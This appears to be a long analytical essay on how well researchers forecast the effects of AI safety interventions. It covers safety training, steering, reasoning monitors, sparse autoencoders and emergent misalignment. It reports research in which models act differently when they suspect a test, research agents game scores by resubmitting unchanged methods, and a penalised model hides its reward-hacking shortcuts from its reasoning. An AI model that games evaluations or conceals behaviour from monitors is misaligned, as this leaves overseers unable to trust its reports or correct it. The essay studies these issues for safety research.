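Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside its given scenario "metagaming", and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an evaluation can overstate how well an intervention works. For example, safety training might cut harmful actions by 16 points when the model suspects a test and by 8 points when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in three-quarters of the evaluation's cases, the measured effect is 14 points. In ordinary use, where it suspects nothing, the effect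 is 8 points, so a forecast of 14 would match the evaluation but be 1.75 times the actual effect. A held-out test has the same problem if the model recognises it as a test.

Published defences against jailbreaks often do worse when other researchers re-test them. Dung and Mai cite the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

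### What 28 safety researchers' ideas achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked 28 technical AI safety researchers to propose fixes for known failures such as deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (going along with what a user believes). The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used each idea to train a small open model three times, with different random seeds.

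Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closes:

closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

If the untrained model behaves well 60% of the time and the trained model 80%, the method has removed half of the failures. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, so it is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. A method that removes 80% of the failures on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. A method also scores zero if the trained model is clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

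Many of the ideas did badly by this standard. On three of the seven failures, no idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so forecasting zero for the best idea on every failure would have been exactly right three times. But an idea can score zero even if it made a real improvement on most of the benchmarks, or if it improved safety but reduced capability too much.

Nobody seems to have predicted the scores. The researchers submitted a training objective, data sources and a procedure for generating data, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner leave it to future research to forecast whether an intervention will work. Each researcher chose the failure they were most confident they could fix, so they presumably expected some success. If the organisers had asked for a predicted score with each idea, they could have checked 30 forecasts by alignment researchers about their own interventions.

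The human ideas were compared with those of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training the model for about 30 minutes and checking the score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, which took them 6.4 hours on average.

The contest was unequal, because people submitted about four ideas per failure and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and could learn from each one. The winner's curse also inflates the agents' best score more, because it was picked from far more scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

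They also started 30 new runs, each from one human idea, and these did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version closed 82% of the gap, more than any human idea for that failure. Someone can therefore identify the right mechanism and still badly misjudge the effect size, which also depends on details of the data and training.

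### Held-out results and side effects

The agents' methods also had to pass a held-out benchmark, on which the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures in the full study. This is strong evidence that the methods help, but it doesn't show by how much. Using several benchmarks in the original tests seems to matter, because the gains did not generalise when the agents improved a method against only one.

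In a re-test by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, benchmark scores failed to predict how training methods would compare in an audit. The researchers repeated the search for methods to reduce sycophancy and power-seeking, this time approving only methods that a language model judged to be unusual. They then had another model invent new situations and question the trained models over several turns. For sycophancy, the best unusual method beat the winner of the unrestricted search on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than no training. For power-seeking, the best unusual method matched the unrestricted winner on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audit.

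The effect was much smaller for sycophancy, where the full set-up closed between 23% and 29% of the gap in the runs used to test its components, compared with 82% for deception. A researcher who forecast 60% for both would have been off by 22 points on deception, compared with 82 for the zero baseline. On sycophancy, the same forecast would have been off by at least 31 points, compared with at most 29 for the baseline.

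The methods that improved safety also made models worse at following instructions, but the capability check was too coarse to detect this. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Because the test had only 200 prompts, each fall on its own was consistent with chance, so every method passed. But if training had no effect on instruction-following, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. This figure is rough because several of the methods share a starting model. Anyone who forecasts only the safety benefit of an intervention is likely to miss losses like these.

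Training can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a 2024 experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers cut a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than any forecast of an increase. One of the 28 researchers avoided the method because of this result. However, the agents used the same family of methods in 95% of their proposals for reducing power-seeking and still outperformed every human idea for doing so, so the risk seems to depend heavily on how the method is applied.

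### Steering compared with a plain prompt

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with the plain-prompt baseline. The model gets an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the steering method has to make it work in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model then grades the result from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formula for the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

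overall score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Two full marks and a 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the overall score 0. This penalises a model that follows the instruction but leaves out baseball, or one that repeats "baseball" over and over. An unsteered model would score close to 0 because nothing prompts it to mention the concept, so each method's score roughly equals its effect.

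Prompting scored 0.894 on average, the best steering method scored 0.543, and steering with sparse autoencoders scored only 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. To steer a model toward baseball, for example, researchers hold the baseball feature at a high value while the model writes.

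The best steering method has a substantial effect compared with doing nothing, and any positive forecast below about 1.09 is more accurate than predicting no effect. Compared with a prompt, its effect is −0.351, so anyone who expected it to improve on prompting had the direction wrong. For sparse autoencoders, a forecast above 0.33 is less accurate than predicting no effect. Many researchers seem to have expected more from the technique, since Jørgensen and Hansen refer to its "original hype" and say that optimism about it has faded. Alignment researchers plausibly overestimated it, but without recorded forecasts nobody can say by how much.

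Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that the first comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They repeated it with 100 randomly chosen features and the existing labels, which language models had written, and got similarly poor results. They then relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag but not on others, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

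With these changes, steering did about as well on several of the websites as fine-tuning, in which researchers train a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better. Part of the improvement may have come from an easier test, because the new labels were simpler and prompting scores also rose. But simpler labels alone would not explain why steering mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well it brought in the concept.

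So a re-test can underestimate how well an intervention works as well as overestimate it. The score of 0.165 is for a typical feature with an automatic label, while the later scores are for features that researchers had picked because they were likely to work. Anyone forecasting the effect of "steering with sparse autoencoders" would need to know which kind of feature the question was about.

Steering also has side effects. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, so the best strength is a compromise. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products. They also suggest that comparing it with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. That training helps explain why prompting works better, but a company choosing between the two only needs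 to know how well each works and what it costs.

Adding baseball to a poem is not a safety behaviour, and steering might do relatively better where an instruction is easy to ignore or override. One of the proposals that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reprint cites an experiment by Irpan and colleagues (2025), who copied activations from a neutral version of a prompt into a version in which the user applies pressure. This raised a small model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%, while training the same model to repeat its neutral answers raised it only from about 49% to 62%. But copying requires a neutral version of every prompt, which nobody has in normal use, so the 37-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what steering would do in a product. Africa and Mani (2026) also found that the training method can reinforce bad tendencies that a model already has.

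According to the same proposal, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that prompting models to be honest improved honesty by 9 to 12 points on a benchmark that tests whether they lie under pressure. Training for consistency gained 13 points in Irpan's experiment. The two tests differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but an instruction that takes almost no effort to add is clearly a serious alternative to more elaborate methods.

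### What monitors catch

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) compared a monitor that reads a model's reasoning with a simpler one that sees only the model's actions and outputs. Both monitors checked coding tasks for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the job properly. GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, was very effective when it could read the other model's reasoning, and much better than the monitor that could not. This advantage depends on the model continuing to write down what it intends to do.

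The simple alternatives to a probe (a classifier that reads activations) are asking a language model the same question and counting the words in the text. In a second test, Wu and colleagues compared both with methods that read activations on detecting whether a passage contained a given concept, and the methods that read activations did better. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because a lie may contain none of the telltale words that fill a passage about a topic like baseball.

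The number of cases a monitor flags in real use doesn't show what share it catches, because the number it missed is unknown. Chen, Wen and Kirchner monitored their research agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. If the monitor caught only half of the cheating, the true rate was nearly 5%. Measuring the detection rate requires a set of cases where somebody already knows whether the agent cheated.

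In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One of these resubmissions ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

### Google's accidental penalty

A reported effect can have the wrong sign if researchers measure it in the wrong place. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results.

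| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

With the penalty, shortcut-related language in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was a great success.

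The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the model's solutions. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Openly mentioned shortcuts fell from about 89 to 80, or 10%. The 61% fall is much larger because it is based on a count of words, and a model can still take a shortcut while mentioning it once instead of three times or describing it in milder terms.

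Shortcut language fell by 61%, but shortcuts themselves, judged by the solutions, rose by 26%. A forecaster who used the drop in language to predict an equal drop in shortcuts would have been wrong by 87 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 26. The first forecast's squared error is about 11 times as large as the second's.

Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty was no longer computed from the model's reasoning. Shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such language. The 26% rise in shortcuts happened over the course of training, and models may learn to take more shortcuts in training anyway, so it does not show that the penalty increased them. The result still shows that a large fall in the language can accompany a rise in the behaviour.

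The run also suggests how quickly a monitor's record can go out of date. A monitor that relies on the model mentioning its shortcuts could catch at most 88.8% of them at the start of training and 63.6% at the end, a re-test ratio of 0.72. The minimum share it misses therefore rises from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that forecast the later detection rate from the earlier one would still have easily beaten the zero baseline, but it would have underestimated the monitor's misses by a factor of about three.

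In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The lesson for forecasters is to ask about an outcome that the intervention does not directly train. For a penalty on reasoning, that outcome is what the model does, preferably as judged by someone who does not see the reasoning.

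### Where the zero baseline is too easy

The table compares the reported effects with the re-tested ones. The two steering rows use scores from 0 to 2 and treat the unsteered model's score as zero. In these rows, the re-tested effect is the gain over a plain prompt.

| Technique | Reported effect | Re-tested effect | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on documents about well-behaved AI, held-out questions | 36 points | 34 points | 0.94 |
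| The same, after standard further training | 36 points | 25 points | 0.69 |
| Filtering text about AI out of the training data, held-out questions | 14 points | 18 points | 1.29 |
| Best steering method, compared with a prompt | 0.543 | −0.351 | −0.65 |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering, compared with a prompt | 0.165 | −0.729 | −4.4 |
| Most a reasoning monitor could catch, start and end of training | 88.8% | 63.6% | 0.72 |
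| Penalty on reasoning, measured by words and then by solutions | 61% fall | 26% rise | −0.43 |

These rows are not a random sample of safety research, and the tests behind them vary widely in difficulty, so their average would mean little. The ratio of 0.94, for example, comes from one of the mildest kinds of re-test, which uses new questions in a familiar format.

The zero baseline is too easy for experts to beat when the technique is training on documents about well-behaved AI. Once a technique removes more than half of the harm, any overestimate is closer to the true result than zero is, and this training removed 80% of misaligned choices on the first set of questions, 85% on the held-out set and 74% after further training. The baseline is also too easy to beat for the best method for addressing deception, at least on the benchmarks used to develop it, and for a reasoning monitor that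 still catches over 60% of shortcuts with few false alarms.

Better baselines exist for all of them. For safety training, an evaluator could use a plain prompt, or discount the published effect by the average ratio from earlier re-tests. For a reasoning monitor, the natural baseline is the detection rate of a monitor that sees only actions. Forecasters could also predict the share of bad behaviour that gets through, because a fall in detection from 89% to 64% raises that share from 11% to 36%.

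A forecast of zero effect is a meaningful baseline for sparse-autoencoder steering, for filtering text about AI out of the training data and for the sycophancy methods. Filtering cut misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set of questions, so a forecast above 28 points would be further from the result than a forecast of zero. Zero is also a meaningful baseline for new ideas like the 30 from safety researchers, because even the best idea scored zero on three of the seven failures.

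## How well people have predicted AI safety results

Measuring over-optimism requires forecasts recorded before the results are known, and few people have recorded any for AI safety results. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, from November 2026, reports that researchers' advance predictions for six safety experiments were fully correct 39.8% of the time on average. The other recorded predictions come mostly from professional forecasters, one critic of a research programme and experts in other fields. Only some of these predictions concern how well a safety intervention works.

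### Defences against altered images

In August 2021 a university research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters win money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three measured capabilities: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and video recognition (Something Something v2).

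The fourth measured robustness, which is closer to safety. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. An attacker changes the pixels very slightly to fool a classifier, and the score is the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
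| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. A forecast of "no change" would have been almost exactly right, because RobustBench, a public leaderboard for these attacks, already listed a defence from March 2021 at 66.6%, and the record had not changed by June 2022. On the other three benchmarks, the forecasters expected some progress and there was more than they expected, so a forecast of "no change" would have been less accurate than theirs. On MATH, where the record was 6.9% in August 2021, it would have been 43.4 points too low.

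The robustness miss is weak evidence of over-optimism, though. The result was inside the forecasters' 90% interval, while the MATH and MMLU results were outside it. The incentives were also small, since each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool came to about $20 per person for each yearly question. And the platform limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, so they may have been more uncertain than their recorded forecasts suggest.

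The forecasters were also predicting a world record, not the effect of a particular intervention. A record depends on how many groups try to beat it and how much computing power they use, as well as on whether their methods work. The record passed 70.4% in early 2023, about eight months later than the forecasters expected. The organiser's review of the 2023 forecasts covered only MATH and MMLU, and nobody seems to have published scores for the later robustness forecasts.

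Over one ten-month period, defences improved more slowly than these forecasters expected. They forecast for money but were not alignment researchers.

### Ten predictions about sparse autoencoders

Stephen Casper, who has written a long series of critiques of interpretability work, made forecasts that are easier to score. On 5 May 2024, he published probabilities for ten things Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. He graded them in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) when the paper appeared later that month.

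| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the output change | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard cheap fine-tuning | 20% | No |
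| Show that a model loses unwanted abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect abnormal inputs without having seen examples | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model's behaviour | 5% | No |

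If Casper had given something a probability p, the paper got 1 − p points for doing it and −p points for not doing it. The total was −0.74, so he concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. This total is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74. It measures bias but not accuracy. Somebody who had given all ten items a 30% chance would have scored zero without distinguishing likely items from unlikely ones.

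Stephen Casper's predictions were very accurate. His Brier score was 0.022, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and 0.30 for predicting that the paper would do none of the ten things. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reprints his original wording, in which he explains that researchers had already done the top three things in earlier papers. A simple rule, that the new paper would do those three things and nothing else on the list, would have beaten him by being right on all ten.

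The other seven predictions are better evidence of what he expected from the technique. His probabilities for them add up to 1, so he expected one success, and there were none. If those probabilities were correct and the seven outcomes were independent, there would still be a 33% chance of no successes. His record is therefore compatible with his having no bias.

Even these seven are not pure forecasts of effectiveness, because a paper can leave out an experiment that would have worked. Grading them also required some judgement. For example, Anthropic found safety-relevant features and used them to change the model's behaviour. Casper counted this as demonstrating a useful type of task but not as fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic hadn't shown that the method could compete with other ways of changing a model.

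Traders on the Manifold prediction market bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The market resolved "no". Since three had already happened, this shows only that researchers achieved anywhere from none to four of the remaining seven.

Casper became more hopeful anyway. In October 2024 he listed eight things the next such paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI might achieve, all of which required sparse autoencoders to compete with other methods. He gave a 60% chance to removing a harmful behaviour about as well as fine-tuning or "unlearning" methods could. Across all eight, his probabilities added up to 1.65 expected achievements. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that this total was too high for a single paper, since a team with one good result would probably publish it on its own.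 On a separate prediction market, the chance of sparse autoencoders beating other methods at a practical task within a year stood at 63%, which Casper thought was too low.

Sparse autoencoders had produced a series of negative results by June 2025, according to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that they are good for discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones. Removing a known harmful behaviour means acting on a known concept, so the 60% looks high. But the eight predictions were about one paper, and poor results in general can't show whether those predictions were right.

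### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent much of 2021 and 2022 working on a classifier to filter the output of a model that continues stories. The classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used adversarial training, in which people search for text that fools the classifier and the researchers then train it on that text.

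Redwood Research wanted to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, according to its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team hoped this would be the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define failure with extremely high reliability, but the project fell short.

On ordinary text, the filter cut injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% even before adversarial training. Adversarial training did not change that performance, but it made the filter harder to fool. Contractors working without tools needed 44 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 20. With a tool that suggested word changes, they needed 26 minutes, up from 13.

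A team can sensibly attempt something that it gives a 10% chance, so its goal isn't a forecast. But one member of the project made a rough numerical guess in an online discussion. He said that the team had not yet tried to find a clear failure in the final classifier without help, but that doing so would probably take at least several hours. If "several hours" means three, he expected an increase of 160 minutes over the original 20. The measured increase was 24 minutes, which gives an inflation factor of nearly 7. His guess missed by 136 minutes, whereas a forecast of no improvement would have missed by 24.

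This may be the closest thing on record to an alignment researcher forecasting the effect size of his own intervention, and a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate. But his was an offhand remark about "crisp" failures, which may be rarer than the ones the contractors were looking for, and the contractors had a lot of practice at fooling classifiers. He was also open about the project's limits and said he had hoped for more progress on defence.

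Some critics later argued that the outcome should have surprised nobody, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers, mostly without success. The critics might have been right about the odds, but their argument can't be scored as a forecast because they chose the comparison after seeing the result. Another commenter thought that earlier attempts to train text models on deliberately difficult examples were a better comparison. One of the people the critics had named replied that their way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on.

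### A harm that researchers did not expect

Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes a result that surprised researchers. He and his colleagues trained models to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. Some of the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment".

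Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed other researchers to find out whether they could have predicted the findings. According to Evans's description, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, respondents rated how surprising or expected each result on a long list would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones, and respondents weren't told which were real. They rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

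This is a good design, because people tend to find a result more obvious once they know it happened. But the public accounts give no sample size, average ratings or response rate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

The ratings can't be scored against a naive baseline, because "surprising" isn't a probability or an effect size. The natural baseline would be that training on insecure code has no effect on other behaviour. That was wrong, and the respondents seem to have believed something close to it. The size of the error depends on the model and the questions. A referee for the published paper noted that models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 3% of the time or less on one set of questions. Betley's reply cites a later study in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the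 time. Two people who both expected some effect could therefore have predicted rates 45 percentage points apart.

People who had seen the result were much less surprised. Many said on social media that it was obvious, though *On Emergent Misalignment* doubts that most of them had expected it. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", while another thought earlier research on how models refuse requests already explained it. Betley answered that complying with a harmful request is different from volunteering harmful answers to an innocent one, and that models trained only to comply behaved differently in his tests.

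The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment hadn't predicted it either. *Finding Emergent Misalignment* reports that they came across it while studying whether models can describe their own habits. One of them happened to ask a model trained on insecure code how well it was aligned with human values, and was surprised by how low it rated itself. The published version of the question that finally exposed the problem gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time.

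The survey shows that researchers can underestimate a harm, which is different from overestimating a remedy. Too much faith in safety training could partly explain the mistake, if respondents expected the good behaviour it produces to survive some bad training data. It can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in base models, which had never been through safety training. The respondents may just have had the wrong idea of how models generalise.

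### Safeguards against biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, described in the first section, is the only one of these cases where a panel of experts forecast how well safeguards would work. The median expert expected safeguards on models and screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders to cut the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%. That would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of risk that more capable AI would add.

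By the doubling rule, this forecast would be less accurate than a forecast of no effect only if the safeguards actually cut the risk by less than 0.55 points. Nobody will be able to check this directly, because the experts described a future with the safeguards and one without, and at most one of the two can happen.

The experts also judged two measures together, and one of them, DNA screening, works outside the AI model. Someone who thinks refusal training does almost nothing could still give the same forecast if they trusted DNA companies' screening. The forecasters were also biosecurity experts and generalists, so their answers don't show what alignment researchers believe.

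### Programmers with AI tools

A trial with no direct connection to safety shows that experts can badly misjudge the effect of an AI intervention. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 tasks from those projects. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, whereas economists had forecast that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts had forecast a 38% cut, and the developers themselves had forecast 24%.

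All three groups got the direction of the effect wrong, so their forecasts were less accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 19 points. The developers missed by 43 points, the machine-learning experts by 57 and the economists by 58. Even after doing the work, the developers still thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake if they judge a technique by how it felt to use, which is a reason to doubt that experience alone produces good forecasts.

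In February 2026 METR published an update with newer AI tools. Developers from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the experiment.

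If 18% is right, the developers' original forecast of 24% would have been close for 2026, while the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% would still have been slightly more than double the true effect. All of these forecasts were about the tools of early 2025, so they were still wrong. But the later estimate shows how quickly a measured effect can go out of date when the models change, so a forecast of how well a monitor or a steering method works also needs to name the model.

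### Too high on some questions and too low on others

These errors went in both directions. Forecasters expected too much from defences against altered images and from AI tools for programmers. The experts in the laboratory trial described in the first section expected language models to help novices far more than the models did. But forecasts of AI capabilities in the same years were often much too low.

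The MATH forecast is the most striking example. The winning result came out on the day of the deadline, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been slightly earlier. But others outside Hypermind made the same error. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, had received about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast. The contest's organiser was also surprised, and suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even less progress, though nobody had asked researchers beforehand. In June 2023 the best MMLU score was 86.4%, again well above what the Hypermind forecasters had thought likely, but the best MATH score, 69.6%, was within their range this time.

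Neither general optimism about AI nor general pessimism about the pace of progress can explain this pattern, because optimism would have made the capability forecasts too high and pessimism would have made the robustness forecast too low.

Forecasters may expect moderate progress everywhere. The Hypermind group predicted gains of 5.8 points on MATH and 3.8 on robustness, but the actual gains were 43.4 and zero. People who can't tell which fields are about to move quickly will underestimate the fast ones and overestimate the slow ones, even if they are not biased toward either. This would explain the directions of the two errors but not their sizes. The forecast gains averaged 4.8 points and the actual gains averaged 21.7, so these forecasters were also too cautious overall.

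Forecast errors may also depend on what the number measures. A benchmark record is the best result from everyone who tried, so a single success can raise it. A trial measures the average effect on everyone who received the treatment, including those it didn't help. Forecasters will underestimate a record if they picture one typical research team, and overestimate an average if they picture a person for whom the tool works well. This would explain the errors in the capability forecasts, the developer trial and the laboratory trial without assuming that forecasters have any general attitude to AI. It doesn't explain the robustness forecasts, because robustness was also measured by a record, which didn't rise at all.

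If this explanation is right, forecasts of a safety intervention's effect should tend to be too high, because the effect is an average over many prompts and the intervention may not change most of them. But forecasts of the best defence that anyone will have built by next year could easily be too low, even when the same researcher makes both.

Researchers might instead be optimistic about safety but cautious about capabilities. The Hypermind contest came closest to testing this, because its forecasters predicted both on the same platform and for the same dates. The results fit the idea, but only one of the four benchmarks measured anything like safety, and the forecasters were not predicting how well their own safety methods would work.

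## Language models as forecasters of experiments

People have recorded few forecasts of AI safety results, but a language model can produce thousands in an afternoon. The predictions in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cost about 40 cents each, while a typical experiment in the paper's collection used about $127 of computing time.

Language models' forecasts could also help explain why people's forecasts are too high. A language model learns about a field mostly from what people write about it, including papers that report successes, but it has no stake in whether a technique works. If its forecasts are as inflated as researchers', that would be evidence that the inflation comes from the literature rather than from motivated reasoning. Tests of language models' forecasts have so far mostly covered ordinary machine-learning experiments, and nobody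 seems to have had them forecast the effect sizes of safety interventions.

### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a set of questions about which of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, does better. A language model extracted methods and results from conference papers, then summarised each method without its results. Wen and colleagues paired two methods only if the same paper had compared them. They labelled the method that did better on more benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students checked the questions against the papers, and the share of wrong labels found in spot checks fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth. The final test set had 1,585 pairs.

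Wen and colleagues then gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). The pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five people judged each pair. The majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Wen and colleagues' system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with a tool for searching older papers, got 29 right (64.4%).

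With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 34% to 63%, and the system's seven-pair lead could be luck. The system did better on the full test set, where it was right on 77% of pairs, so the experts might have done better on typical pairs too. The best expert on each topic averaged 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked these people after grading the answers. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, so 60% is not evidence of skill. The experts also often preferred ideas with complex mathematics that turned out to be the worse of the two.

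Each model answered every question twice, with the two ideas in a different order, and scored only if it picked the right idea both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% without the extra training as no better than random guessing. But if its two answers differed on 30% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 74% of the others.

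The trained system did more than pick the newer idea, since it was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Always picking the newer idea would often be right, because authors seldom publish a method that loses to its predecessors.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on the task was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They kept only pairs whose scores were at least 0.8 standard deviations apart, much as Wen and colleagues dropped ties. This gives every question a clear answer, but it removes the cases where neither idea makes much difference, so a forecaster who correctly believes that most new methods do very little gets no credit.

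### Will this training data make a model misbehave?

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, is more directly about safety. They trained 17 models on various subsets of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure. Ten datasets contain subtly bad behaviour, such as a business adviser who praises clients' flawed plans. Six contain ordinary factual questions and answers, and the other 16 are samples of real training data, most of them with bad examples mixed in. They label the outcome of each training run as follows.

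1. Before training, the model answers 200 multiple-choice questions about a failure, 20 times each. One option in each question is misaligned, and the failure rate is how often the model picks it.
2. The model answers the same questions after training.
3. A statistical test compares the two rates question by question. The rise must be significant at the 5% level.
4. The average rise must also exceed a threshold, which is the average rise after training on the harmless factual datasets plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Chen and colleagues set the multiple separately for each model, so that harmless training would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time.

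For example, if harmless training raises flattery by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the multiple is 3, the threshold is 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 points. The answer is "yes" only if the rise passes both tests.

The forecaster receives a description of the failure, some sample questions, 100 training examples and the model's failure rate before training, then gives a probability that the model will develop the failure. Chen and colleagues compared forecasters with seven baselines. Four use no evidence: they always answer yes, always answer no, always answer 50% or guess at random. The other three use earlier training runs, for instance by checking whether most other models trained on the same dataset developed the failure.

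The table gives AUROC and Brier scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and higher is better. For the Brier score, lower is better.

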